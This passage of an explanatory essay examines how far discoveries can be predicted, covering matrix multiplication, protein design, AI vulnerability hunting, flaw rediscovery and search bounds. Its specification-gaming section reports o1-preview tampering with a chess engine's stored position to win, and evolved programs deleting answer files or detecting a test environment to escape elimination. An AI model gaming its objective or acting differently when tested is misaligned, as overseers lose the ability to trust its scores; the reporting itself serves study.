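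For 2-by-2 matrices, the condition nearly determines the answer, because a change of coordinates provably turns any scheme with seven multiplications into any other. Larger matrices lack this uniqueness. *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices* (2026) collects a large number of schemes with 23 multiplications, the lowest known total for that size. *Certified local rank and uniqueness barriers for a 48-term matrix-multiplication decomposition* (Agarwal, 2026) shows that 4-by-4 matrices have infinitely many schemes with 48 multiplications that no change of coordinates turns into one another.

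Agarwal also proves that getting below 48 by altering one particular scheme requires replacing at least 13 of its products. A search that starts from that scheme, changes only a few products at a time and never accepts a longer scheme therefore can't succeed. The record was still 48 in October 2026, but Dumas, Pernet and colleagues had cut the additions and other minor operations from 315 to 204 in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026). *Neural Learning of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* (2026) gives 34 as the best proven lower bound. The research group Epoch AI lists finding a scheme with 47 products as an unsolved problem, and says in *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* that the view that 48 is the minimum is "not widely believed". Mathematicians expect a better scheme without knowing what it will be, which is another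 case of Vingean uncertainty.

### Designs that mostly fail

A designer can't always check a design by calculation. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code (*GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*). In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 received the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins and designed small proteins to bind to them. Specialized biology models supplied the amino acid sequences and selected which candidates to test. The protein company Onava then made 322 of the candidates, and 35 (10.9 percent) bound their targets.

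The number of designed proteins that bound varied widely by target. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists 18 for IL-17A, 8 for VEGF-A, 5 for PD-L1, 3 for IL-7Rα and 1 for TrkA. GPT-6 did far better when it started from a protein that already worked. Of 182 new sequences for the binding loops of small antibodies, 128 bound, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026).

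All 322 designs had looked promising enough to test, and 287 of them failed. This doesn't necessarily mean that the designers were overconfident. A forecast of an 11 percent chance for every design would have had a log loss of about 0.5 bits per design, compared with about 3 bits for a forecast of 90 percent. Neither forecast could have identified the 35 successful designs in advance, because each gave every design the same probability.

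The success rate also depends on the design model. 凤凰网 notes that the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design model, reported a success rate of 19 percent. Biohub, a research organization, reports between 36 and 88 percent for compact binders designed with its own model. The two studies shared only one target, PD-L1, so these figures don't rank the models reliably, but they suggest that better models can predict more of what the laboratory will find. OpenAI wrote about an earlier project, in *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, that purely computational tests of protein models are often of limited value.

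Even if a predictor has to search, how much the search helps depends on how well it can test candidates. When reading a paper on matrix multiplication, it could in principle generate schemes and test them exactly. For a paper on protein binding, it has no laboratory, so it can score candidate designs only with what it has learned about proteins. If that knowledge is poor, more searching will mostly produce more designs that look good and fail.

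### Can anyone list what is possible?

The examples so far have a fixed set of candidates, even if it is enormous. Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012), in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, argue that evolution has no such set. To predict how the planets move, a physicist first chooses the quantities that describe them, such as position and velocity, and then writes equations for how those quantities change. In evolution, the quantities that matter are the features that affect survival, and new ones keep appearing.

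Kauffman's usual example is the swim bladder, an air-filled organ that keeps a fish at its depth and that evolved from the lungs of earlier fish. Once swim bladders existed, a worm or a bacterium could evolve to live inside one. Before then, nobody could have listed living in a swim bladder as a way to survive. Kauffman and his two coauthors argue that biologists can't write equations over possibilities they can't state beforehand, and conclude that no law entails what evolution produces. They use the term "enablement" for the way a swim bladder makes such a worm possible without causing it.

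This argument wrongly infers what laws determine from what people can list. Rule 110 is a counterexample. Its possible rows are all sequences of 0s and 1s, and its rule entails every later row, yet nobody could have listed the structures that travel across those rows without first exploring what the rule does. Likewise, the worm in the swim bladder was always one of the possible arrangements of atoms, even though no biologist had a name for it. Longo, Montévil and Kauffman can fairly reply that a list of atomic arrangements doesn't show which differences matter to an organism, but that supports only the weaker conclusion that biologists can't derive what will evolve.

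The weaker conclusion still makes prediction harder, though it has exceptions. Fisher's sex ratio, for example, would hold even if a new way of determining sex evolved.

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes et al., 2024) defines open-endedness by how well an observer can predict the later artifacts a system produces from the earlier ones. The artifacts are novel if, whenever the observer stops learning, they eventually become harder and harder for that observer to predict. They are learnable if seeing more of the history makes a given later artifact easier to predict. A system is open-ended for that observer if its artifacts are both novel and learnable.

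A pattern that repeats forever isn't novel, because an observer who has learned it has no further losses. A series of fair coin flips isn't learnable, because the observer's loss on each flip is 1 bit no matter how many they have seen. The definition's great advantage is that we can apply it in experiments. If we fix the observer, we can measure the losses, for instance by asking people to predict what a system will do next.

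But the definition also admits systems that invent nothing. A machine that flips a coin once a day and publishes the complete list of flips so far would qualify. An observer who stops reading on day 10 has a loss of 2 bits on the day-12 list and 10 bits on the day-20 list, so the lists are novel. An observer who reads until day 15 has a loss of only 5 bits on the day-20 list, so the lists are also learnable. We could exclude the machine by choosing a loss that ignores coin flips, but then the definition would depend on our own judgment of what is interesting.

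Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the observer and on what that observer can learn, and they leave open whether all reasonable observers would agree. So even if mathematics is open-ended for mathematicians, it may not be for a much stronger predictor. We can use the definition to test whether a given observer can predict new finds, but not to show that no observer could.

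### Inventions made more than once

Different people often make the same invention independently, which suggests that inventions are at least partly predictable. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at around the same time. The list includes calculus, natural selection and the telephone. Ogburn and Thomas argued that inventions become nearly inevitable once a culture has the necessary parts.

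Another sociologist, Robert Merton, later studied 264 such cases with Elinor Barber. Two people had made the discovery in 179 of them, three in 51 and four in 17. Merton thought that repeated discovery was the normal pattern, and that many discoveries have only one discoverer because others working on the same problem gave up when they heard the news.

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed in 1963 that chance could produce numbers close to Merton's counts of repeated discoveries. Suppose 1,000 scientists each pick one of 1,000 possible discoveries at random. On average, 184 discoveries will go to two scientists, 61 to three and 15 to four. Nobody will pick 368 of them. Scientists don't choose at random, but a long list of repeated discoveries is compatible with people missing more than a third of what they could have found.

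These lists also count inventions by name. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both count as inventors of the telephone, whether or not their devices had the same parts. The lists therefore measure how often people reach the same function or idea, which helps in predicting that a telephone will soon exist but much less in predicting its wiring.

In matrix multiplication, different searches can reach the same number of multiplications with different schemes. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic mention an earlier announcement of a result similar to AlphaEvolve's, so AlphaEvolve's count of 48 may be a repeated discovery. *Fast Matrix Multiplication via Ternary Meta Flip Graphs* (2025) describes a different kind of search, which takes random walks from one correct scheme to another. It matched the best known counts for 32 schemes using only the coefficients −1, 0 and 1. One of these schemes multiplies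 a 4-by-4 matrix by a 4-by-8 matrix in 96 multiplications, a count AlphaEvolve had already reached using complex numbers.

AlphaEvolve also worked on more than 50 other mathematical problems, starting from simple or random constructions. It rediscovered the best known construction in about 75 percent of cases and beat it in about 20 percent. A predictor that always named the best known construction would have done fairly well, partly because many of those constructions are probably already optimal, as Novikov and colleagues point out. Most of its errors would have been on the problems where AlphaEvolve found something better. The language models' training data may also have included some of the old constructions, so the rediscoveries are weaker evidence of convergence than they would be from a system trained without them.

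### Twelve flasks of bacteria

Biologists can rerun evolution on a small scale, whereas historians can't rerun the nineteenth century to see whether somebody else would invent the telephone. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from nearly identical ancestors and gave them the same food, a little glucose each day. He and Michael Travisano reported in 1994 that after 10,000 generations all twelve grew considerably faster than their ancestor and had larger cells.

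Later genetic studies found that the populations often had mutations in the same genes, but rarely identical ones. Someone who had watched one flask could have confidently predicted faster growth in the others. They could have predicted some of the affected genes with moderate success, but would have done badly on the individual mutations.

The flasks also contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, one of the twelve populations evolved the ability to use it. Lenski's group had frozen samples along the way, so Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski could restart the population from earlier generations. In their results, published in 2008, citrate users evolved again in a few of the restarted cultures, but only in those from generation 20,000 or later. By then the population had apparently acquired some change that made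 the final step more likely. A predictor given only the ancestor and the food would have had no basis for singling out that population, and specifying one of twelve takes about 3.6 bits.

How readily *E. coli* evolves citrate use depends on the conditions it grows in, so the one population in twelve that evolved it in Lenski's experiment is not a fixed measure of the difficulty. In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen and colleagues selected directly for citrate use by growing *E. coli* in conditions where it was a much greater advantage. Citrate users appeared dozens of times, within about 100 generations. Someone who knew what each laboratory was selecting for could have expected citrate use in Van Hofwegen's cultures and been surprised to see it in Lenski's.

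## Exploits in software and in stated objectives

One population in Lenski's flasks evolved a way to live on citrate, which was not there as food. Engineers who set rules for a computer often get similar surprises. An exploit is an input or strategy that follows a system's rules as written but defeats their purpose. In software, the written rules are the program itself, which the computer carries out exactly. When people train or evolve a program to get a high score, the written rules are the scoring formula, and an exploit is a way to score well without doing what they intended.

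### Testing for flaws and locating them

One harmful input is enough to show that a program isn't secure. But the condition "no exploit remains" is worded the same way for every program, so OpenBSD's developers couldn't use it to locate their flaw. Developers can't try every input either. There are 2^8,192 possible one-kilobyte files, and a computer trying a million a second would test about 2^45 of them in a year.

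Testers therefore try a sample, often by fuzzing, an automated method that feeds a program millions of randomly generated files and watches for crashes. Carlini and colleagues describe FFmpeg, which processes video for nearly every major service, as one of the most thoroughly tested programs in the world. Claude Mythos Preview, the model that found the OpenBSD flaw, also found one in FFmpeg that dates from 2010, when programmers reorganized some code from 2003. Only a file quite unlike normal video triggers it, and every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed it for 16 years. The flaw isn't critical, and Carlini and colleagues expect it would be hard to turn into a working attack.

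Fuzzing works because crashes are easy to notice. Many of them come from memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory it should be using. A standard tool detects these errors very reliably. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, reported 112 flaws in the Firefox browser, and all of them were real.

Logic bugs are harder to test for. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines them as behavior that conflicts with the implicit rules for how a program should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures automated tools detect. For example, nothing crashes when a website shows one customer another customer's invoices. A tester can recognize the problem only by knowing a rule that the developers may never have written down. So "no exploit remains" isn't a usable test for logic bugs until somebody has stated what the program should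 and shouldn't do. Anthropic tried four ways of finding such bugs with language models, and the simplest ones worked best.

### What AI systems found in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. The organizers had planted 63 flaws in real open-source software, and seven teams entered AI systems to find and repair them. *SoK* (2026), a later study of the competition, reports that the systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the planted flaws, or 86 percent, compared with 37 percent in the semifinal a year earlier, and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, so the organizers had no list of these in advance.

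Big Sleep, an AI agent that Google built to look for unknown flaws, found its first one in real software by November 2024, according to Google's *A summer of security*. In 2025 it found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Techzine reports that years of fuzzing and manual inspection had missed it. Google's analysts had already seen signs that attackers were preparing to exploit something in SQLite, but they couldn't work out which flaw, much as an onlooker could expect Deep Blue to win without knowing its moves.

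Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous to release and at first gave it to about 50 organizations that maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and these organizations had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing the model. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6, so the search with the weaker model had missed most of them.

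Anthropic also searches open-source software with its models. Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 possible flaws as of 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94 percent. That rate may not hold for the rest, because Anthropic prioritizes severe flaws. It had reported 5,087 flaws, including some without outside review, to the developers of 680 projects. It knew that 629 of those flaws had been fixed.

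Nobody knew about these flaws beforehand, so, as Carlini and colleagues point out, the model can't have remembered them from bug reports. Claude found them by searching. In a typical run, it reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be, and runs the program to check. The results show that search is an effective way to find flaws, but they don't show that a system that only predicts the text of bug reports must also search.

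They also give a rough idea of how much there is to predict. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview once on each of about 7,000 entry points, where outside data enters a program. It caused 595 crashes of the two mildest kinds and took complete control of ten targets. Someone who knew in advance only that exactly ten of the runs would end in complete control would still have needed about 106 bits to specify which ten.

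Claude easily removes part of that uncertainty by rating each file in a project, before searching it, from 1 to 5 for how likely the file is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that processes raw data from the internet might get a 5. An experienced programmer could give similar ratings without finding any flaws.

### High scores by unintended means

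People who write an objective for a program have one advantage over people who defend software, which is that they wrote the rule themselves and it may be only a line long. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, collects cases in which such a rule produced results that the people who wrote it had not expected. The cases come from researchers who evolve programs or simulated creatures by making altered copies of those that score well.

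Researchers using evolutionary search to repair a faulty sorting program tested whether the items in the output were in order. The search produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it had no items out of order. In another experiment, programs were scored on how closely their output matched correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring program, with nothing left to compare, gave every candidate a perfect score.

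Students at the University of Texas entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One program had evolved to place a mark very far from all the others. Its opponents tried to enlarge their stored copy of the board to include the mark, ran out of memory, crashed and lost the game.

The designers could have derived the empty list from their objective without evolving anything. The test counted items out of order, and anyone who asked for the simplest output with a count of zero would have found the answer almost at once. The condition identifies an answer, much as Fisher's equation does. But the researchers had the intended task in mind, so they had no particular reason to ask that question.

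They could not have derived the other two results from the objectives alone, because "win at tic-tac-toe" doesn't specify how a rival program stores the board, and "match the correct answers" doesn't specify what happens if the answers are missing. Someone would have had to read the opponents' code or the scoring program and look for weaknesses, which is the same work as looking for a flaw in FFmpeg.

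Closing one loophole may also leave others open. Charles Ofria, who studies evolution in populations of self-copying programs, wanted to remove every mutation that made a program copy itself faster. He ran each mutant in a separate test environment and eliminated the fast ones. The population evolved to recognize the test environment by its inputs and to stop copying there. Ofria made the test inputs resemble the normal ones, and the population evolved to copy itself only some of the time, at random, so that some fast programs still passed. The second exploit surprised him even though he knew the objective, the environment and the first exploit.

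Language models have produced similar results. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues at Palisade Research told models to win against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, and gave them access to the computer that ran the game. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to tamper with the game in about 37 percent of its runs and won that way in about 6 percent, for instance by changing the stored position so that the engine resigned.

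Someone predicting o1-preview's behavior could have noticed that it had been told to win, that ordinary play wouldn't achieve this, and that it could edit files. These facts give tampering a substantial probability, whereas chess strength alone would suggest that the model would lose every game. The same facts don't show which file it would change, or why it played on normally in most games.

### How often two parties find the same flaw

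If flaws were easy to predict, people searching separately would often find the same ones. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for about three years, and then two groups found it within days of each other. Two studies from 2017 measured how often separate searchers find the same flaw and got quite different answers.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) collected more than 2,600 flaws, nearly all of them serious, in two browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL. It counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two parties had reported it. The overall rediscovery rate was 12.7 percent. The rate was 21.9 percent for Android (77 of 352 flaws), 10.8 percent for the Chrome browser (195 of 1,798) and 3.5 percent for OpenSSL (2 of 57).

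Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied a private collection of more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016, each using a flaw that had no public fix at the time. After a year, other people had found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of the flaws. On average, an exploit lasted 6.9 years before its flaw became public.

The two rates cover different lengths of time. Hardly anyone has a reason to report a flaw again once it is public, so Herr and colleagues could only count second reports that arrived before then. For Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of these arrived within a month of the first report. According to CyberScoop, the rate in Ablon and Bogart's collection was only 0.87 percent after 90 days. Over periods of a few months, the gap is therefore probably closer to a factor of ten than to the apparent factor of about two.

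A simple model shows how a gap that large could arise. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, all equally easy to find, and outsiders send in 60 reports a year, each about one flaw at random. Each flaw then has about a 6 percent chance of being reported that year. Now suppose that 20 of the flaws are much easier to find and account for half the reports. Each of those 20 has a 78 percent chance of being reported, and each of the other 980 has a 3 percent chance.

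The two studies probably drew on different parts of such a mixture. Herr and colleagues used reports to software makers, many from people who use the same freely available tools, and their count includes flaws that both an outsider and Google's automated tester found. Ablon and Bogart's exploits came from specialists who kept their finds secret. Threatpost's *Zero days have staying power* reports Ablon and Bogart's explanation that private and public searchers use different tools and want different kinds of flaw.

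Ablon and Bogart could also count a rediscovery only if it became public. If a foreign government had found one of the flaws and kept quiet, they would still have counted it as undiscovered. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes the related objection that how often secret flaws become public isn't quite what most worries critics of government stockpiles. It also notes that the collection of flaws is small and may be unusual.

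In this model, a predictor that knew all 1,000 flaws, each equally easy to find, would still have a log loss of about 10 bits when predicting which one the next report describes. With the 20 easy flaws, the average loss falls to about 8 bits. Ablon and Bogart looked for characteristics that would indicate whether a flaw would stay secret for a long or short time, and found none. So even complete knowledge of a flaw may not help much in predicting when somebody else will find it.

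Copies of the same AI model may find the same flaws more often than different people do. Carlini and colleagues tell each copy of Claude to concentrate on a different file, partly so that the copies don't find the same flaw hundreds of times. This suggests that someone with the same model and starting instructions could predict many of its finds by running it, though Carlini and colleagues don't say how often copies find the same flaw when they aren't given different files.

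There is still little data on how often AI finds flaws that others have already found. Anthropic's count of confirmed flaws includes some that other people had already reported, but its published totals don't show how many. In DARPA's final, one of the 18 unplanted flaws (5.6 percent) was a duplicate, because the software's maintainers had found and repaired it in parallel. That sample is far too small to compare with the 2017 rates. According to Google Cloud, attackers also already knew about the SQLite flaw that Big Sleep found.

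OpenSSL gives some evidence in the other direction. Schneier (2026), in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, quotes the security company AISLE, whose AI system was the first to find all twelve flaws that OpenSSL announced in January 2026. AISLE is also credited with 13 of the 14 OpenSSL flaws that received official identifiers for 2025. Many people had examined this library since Heartbleed, so its remaining flaws can't have been obvious. Anthropic's list for 2026 includes another OpenSSL flaw, rated critical, which AISLE's system either missed or could not have found because the flaw entered the code later.

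Defenders sometimes have to bet that they will find the same flaws as attackers. In 2026, after attackers had stolen source code from companies, Google's security firm Mandiant searched the code with AI agents. The agents found more than 100 verified, serious flaws in two days, according to Help Net Security's *Google's AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities*. Repairing those flaws protects the companies from the attackers only to the extent that the attackers would have found the same ones.

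### When the answer is "none"

For some programs and some kinds of flaw, anyone can now predict what a search will find. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The proofs cover 239 entry points that fuzzers use to test these libraries, and show that the test programs always finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. It is therefore nearly certain that a fuzzer will find none of these flaws there.

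EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the input size limit as 64 megabytes. That allows more than 2^500,000,000 possible inputs, too many for any amount of testing to cover. A proof can cover them all because it deals with the program's instructions rather than individual inputs. For example, a program might add up a list of numbers by starting at the first position and checking before each move that the list has a next position. If its current position is inside the list, its next position must be too, so it never reads outside the list, however long the list is.

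Proofs for real libraries are far longer. According to *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026), Claude wrote a billion lines of Rocq for the project. Rocq is the current name of Coq, which also checked the busy beaver proof. People had previously needed about 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of a small operating system.

Attempting a proof can also help locate flaws. If the attempt fails at some step, the instruction that step concerns may be wrong, so the developer knows where to look. Thebare claim "no exploit remains" doesn't indicate where to look until somebody works out what it requires of each instruction. During the project, Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years, and in some cases it had to fix the code before it could complete the proof.

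The proofs assume a mathematical model of one type of processor, RISC-V, and of the Linux operating system, and they cover programs that do one thing at a time. They don't rule out flaws that appear only on other hardware or when an application uses the library in a way the test programs don't. They also don't rule out most logic bugs, such as one that makes a library decode a photograph with the wrong colors but still finish normally.

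Keles is optimistic about such proofs but points out that verified systems can still have bugs. Mason (2026) relays an example in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, in which Claude helped test a program with a correctness proof in Lean. In 105 million runs, the application's own code had no memory errors. The tests found two bugs, both in code the proofs didn't cover. One was in the runtime, the supporting software the program needs to run, and the other was in an unverified part of the application. A tester who had read the proofs first could have skipped the proved code and started with those two places.

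## How a good prediction of a find can be turned into a search for it

A tester with a fair idea of where a program's flaws are will find one sooner, as will a mathematician with a fair idea of what a proof looks like. If a predictor gives correct proofs a reasonable probability before anyone has written one, it can be used to generate candidate proofs, and a checker can test each until one passes. The predictor and checker together make a search program. That program can't be faster than the fastest possible way of finding proofs, which limits how good the predictor can be.

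Arbital's argument about Deep Blue applies this idea to perfect predictions, which a player could copy. With a checker to test each guess, the idea also applies to very imperfect predictions, because a predictor that is right once in a million tries can still find a proof if it is run enough times.

### Sampling and checking

A program can sample the next token from a language model's probabilities, add it to the text, and repeat until the text is complete. Suppose it starts from a problem statement and takes t steps to produce an answer and v steps to check it. If the model gives all valid answers a total probability of q, each try succeeds with probability q, so finding a valid answer takes 1/q tries, or (t + v)/q steps, on average.

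Now take a family of problems, and suppose that no method solves them for less than S steps on average. Sampling and checking is a method too, so its average cost can't be below S. That cost is t + v times the average of 1/q, which gives:

```
average of 1/q  ≥  S / (t + v)
```

If all the problems are equally hard for the predictor, q is the same every time and can be at most (t + v)/S. For example, if S = 2^60 and t + v = 2^40, q is at most 2^−20, or about one in a million. At a billion steps a second, solving a problem would take at least 37 years on average, and one try would take 18 minutes. The predictor can't give a valid find in a record a higher probability than it gives all valid finds together, so its log loss on that find is at least 20 bits. Doubling the predictor's time lowers this floor by one bit, and the floor disappears only when the predictor has about 2^60 steps.

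The 20 bits cover everything between the problem statement and the end of the find, including any bits the predictor loses when the introduction reveals the main idea.

Some predictors could get close to the floor. Suppose a program can finish any proof in the family in 2^40 steps given the right 20-bit hint, and there is no better way to find the hint than to try every possible one. If the paper states the hint first, a predictor that uses this program loses 20 bits on the hint and almost nothing on the proof. Trying half the hints takes 2^59 steps, so the floor here is 19 bits.

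In other cases the loss is far above the floor. Besides products of primes, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* mentions lists that give the hash of a text before the text itself. A hash function scrambles a text into a number that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Suppose each text is a random string of 51 bits, one hash takes 2^10 steps to compute, and the fastest way to reverse a hash is to try strings one by one. Finding the text then means trying half of the 2^51 strings on average, which takes 2^60 steps. A predictor with 2^40 steps can try 2^30 strings before it predicts, or about one in two million. It nearly always fails to find the text and has to spread its probability over the untested strings. Its average loss stays within 0.0001 bits of the 51 bits it would have lost without any tests.

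### Hard on average and hard nearly always

When some problems are easier than others, the formula constrains log loss much less, because it limits the average of 1/q, whereas the average log loss depends on the logarithm of 1/q. Suppose a predictor gives valid finds a total probability of 1/2 on 999 problems out of 1,000 and 2^−30 on the remaining one. The average of 1/q is slightly more than 2^20, as the worked example requires, and the one bad case accounts for almost all of this expected searching. But the average of log₂(1/q) is only about 1 bit.

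To restore the lower bound on the average loss, we have to assume that nearly every problem is hard. Suppose no method solves more than 1 percent of the family within 2^60 steps. In that time we can sample and check 2^20 candidates, which succeeds at least 63 percent of the time on any problem where q is at least 2^−20. So q can be that high on at most 1.6 percent of the problems, and the average loss is at least 19.6 bits. Cryptographers often assume this kind of hardness, but nobody has good grounds for assuming it of published theorems, many of which are routine.

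Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) study the same gap in language models in *The Coverage Principle*. Best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the best, depends on what they call coverage, which is roughly how rarely the model gives an answer less than 1/N of the probability that answer has in the data. When they trained models on a graph puzzle, the average loss kept improving while coverage sometimes got worse.

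A predictor can also have a high log loss and still be excellent for search. If a proof has 100 sentences and the author could have worded each in two equally good ways, the wording alone adds 100 bits to the predictor's loss. But if every version passes the checker, q is 1 and the first try succeeds. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the excess loss grew in proportion to the length of the answers, but coverage didn't fall.

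The argument also needs a family of problems, because for any single theorem there is a program that just prints the proof. Even for a family, S depends on what the predictor has stored. In the example, a predictor with a table of all 2^51 strings, arranged by hash, could reverse any hash almost at once. The strings alone would fill about 14 petabytes, and computing their hashes would take 2^61 steps, but someone would have to compute them only once. So the assumption that S is 2^60 holds only for predictors without such a table.

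### Levin's universal search

The rule that total search time equals running time divided by probability is much older than language models. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a search that needs no predictor. As *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* explains, it runs every possible program at once and gives a program of l bits a fraction 2^−l of the computing time. It checks their outputs and stops at the first valid answer.

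One version works in phases. In phase i, every program of length l shorter than i bits runs for 2^(i−l) steps, which is a fraction 2^−l of 2^i. A 20-bit program that needs 2^40 steps to find and check the answer therefore finishes in phase 60. If no program is the beginning of another, the fractions add up to at most 1, so all the phases through phase 60 take fewer than 2^61 steps together. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) gives the general bound as 2^l times the program's running time, including the time to verify its answer. If we read 2^−l as the probability that this program is the right one, the bound is the same as for sampling and checking, and the 20 bits again raise the number of steps from 2^40 to 2^60.

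Levin (2022), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, points out that every wasted bit in a program's description doubles the search time. A language that takes 30 unnecessary bits to express an idea therefore makes the search about a billion times slower. Levin suspects that human brains have a very economical language built in, since people largely agree on which ideas are neat and which are cumbersome, but he calls this just a feeling.

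Levin also argues that this kind of search lets us ask how hard one particular proof is to find, rather than how hard theorems are in general. We can ask this because the universal machine that runs the programs is fixed in advance. If the machine had the proof of Fermat's theorem built in, finding that proof would look trivial, so the difficulty depends on what the searcher starts with, as it does for a predictor.

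### Levin tree search

The probabilities can come from a predictor instead of from program lengths. *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues, 2018) applies this to puzzles solved by a sequence of moves. The possible sequences form a tree, and a trained network, called the policy, gives each move a probability. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its moves. The search always continues from the position with the smallest ratio of depth to path probability. It therefore examines at most d/p positions before it reaches a solution d moves deep with path probability p.

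For a solution of 20 moves, the search is guaranteed to examine at most about 21 million positions if the policy gives each correct move a probability of 50 percent, and at most 164 if it gives each one 90 percent. Dividing by depth matters because a program that always followed the most probable path could get stuck in an endless sequence of near-certain moves and never look anywhere else.

Orseau and colleagues tested this on 1,000 levels of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. The network solved 669 levels when it played each one once, choosing moves at random with its own probabilities, and 881 with up to 200 tries per level. Levin tree search with the same network solved all 1,000 and examined about 6,600 positions per level on average. The network had been able to learn only from the easiest levels, about 65 percent of the total, so the search made up for gaps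 in its training. The search solved only 88 levels when all moves had equal probabilities and it was limited to 100,000 positions per level.

Tree search is the wrong choice when there are many solutions. In a tree with about a million equally likely paths of 20 moves, half of them solutions, it examines roughly a million positions before reaching a solution. Sampling whole paths takes two tries on average, because the expected number of tries depends on the total probability of all solutions.

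Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2023), in *Levin Tree Search with Context Models*, trained policies on d/p instead of log loss. At a fixed depth, lowering a solution's path probability from 2^−20 to 2^−30 multiplies d/p by 1,024 but raises log loss only from 20 bits to 30. One of their policies solves a scrambled Rubik's cube after examining a few hundred positions, where earlier machine-learning methods needed hundreds of thousands. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) uses the same method with a language model, searching through partial solutions instead of positions.

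### Four ways to meet the bound

To predict a hard family of finds well, a predictor must search while it predicts, rely on an earlier search, or use a shortcut from theory.

Searching at the time of prediction takes many steps, and the hash example shows that a partial search may be worthless. How much a partial search helps depends on whether wrong guesses give any information. Silva (2026), in *The program is still there*, proves this for puzzles with k hidden binary choices, where the score improves only when a whole block is correct. With 60 choices, the best method needs an average of 31 guesses for blocks of one, 3,070 for blocks of ten, and about 2^59 for a single block of 60. A predictor with time for a few thousand guesses could solve the first two puzzles but would almost certainly fail on the last.

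Training data can contain the results of earlier searches, including finds that other people made and methods that worked on similar problems. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, prove that, in their setting of problems with a checker, the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up from training equals the information that the training data share with the solution. Data that share 20 bits with a proof can make finding it about a million times faster. Achille and Soatto also show that a system with no time limit need not learn anything, because it can try every answer.

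Training is itself a search, and it can also do work that the network would otherwise do while running. Hubinger and colleagues compare the two in a simple model, which they admit rests on questionable assumptions. They measure optimization in bits, one for each halving of the set of candidates. Suppose training can supply 10,000 bits in total, and it takes 1,000 of them to give the network a search procedure worth 10 bits on every problem. If there are 10 kinds of problem that have nothing in common, each kind gets 1,000 bits without the search procedure and 900 + 10 = 910 with it. If there are 1,000 kinds, each gets 10 bits without it and 9 + 10 = 19 with it. Searching while running therefore becomes more attractive as the problems become more varied.

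A shortcut from theory lets a problem be solved with less computation than it seemed to need. For example, in one version of Silva's puzzle with a single block of 60 choices, the choices are the digits of a hidden binary number, and anyone who reads the first term of the output can work out each digit with a few arithmetic operations. Silva also proves that, under certain conditions, each bit of knowledge about a problem's structure removes at most one bit of search for methods that receive only scores. If one-way functions exist, every fast method misses almost all the answers in some families, even though each answer has a short, fast program.

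Shortcuts are the main reason to distrust any value of S for real mathematics. Levin recalls that around 1960, Andrei Kolmogorov challenged mathematicians at a seminar with the common belief that multiplying two n-digit numbers takes on the order of n² steps. Anatoly Karatsuba soon found a faster way, and later methods need little more than n steps. Levin writes that we have "no idea about intrinsic difficulty" of tasks like finding proofs. A value such as 2^60 is therefore an assumption, and a predictor with a low loss may have found a better method.

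A predictor that can't reverse a hash can always give all the strings equal probability, accept a loss of 51 bits, and go on to predict the rest of the page.

### The find that somebody recorded

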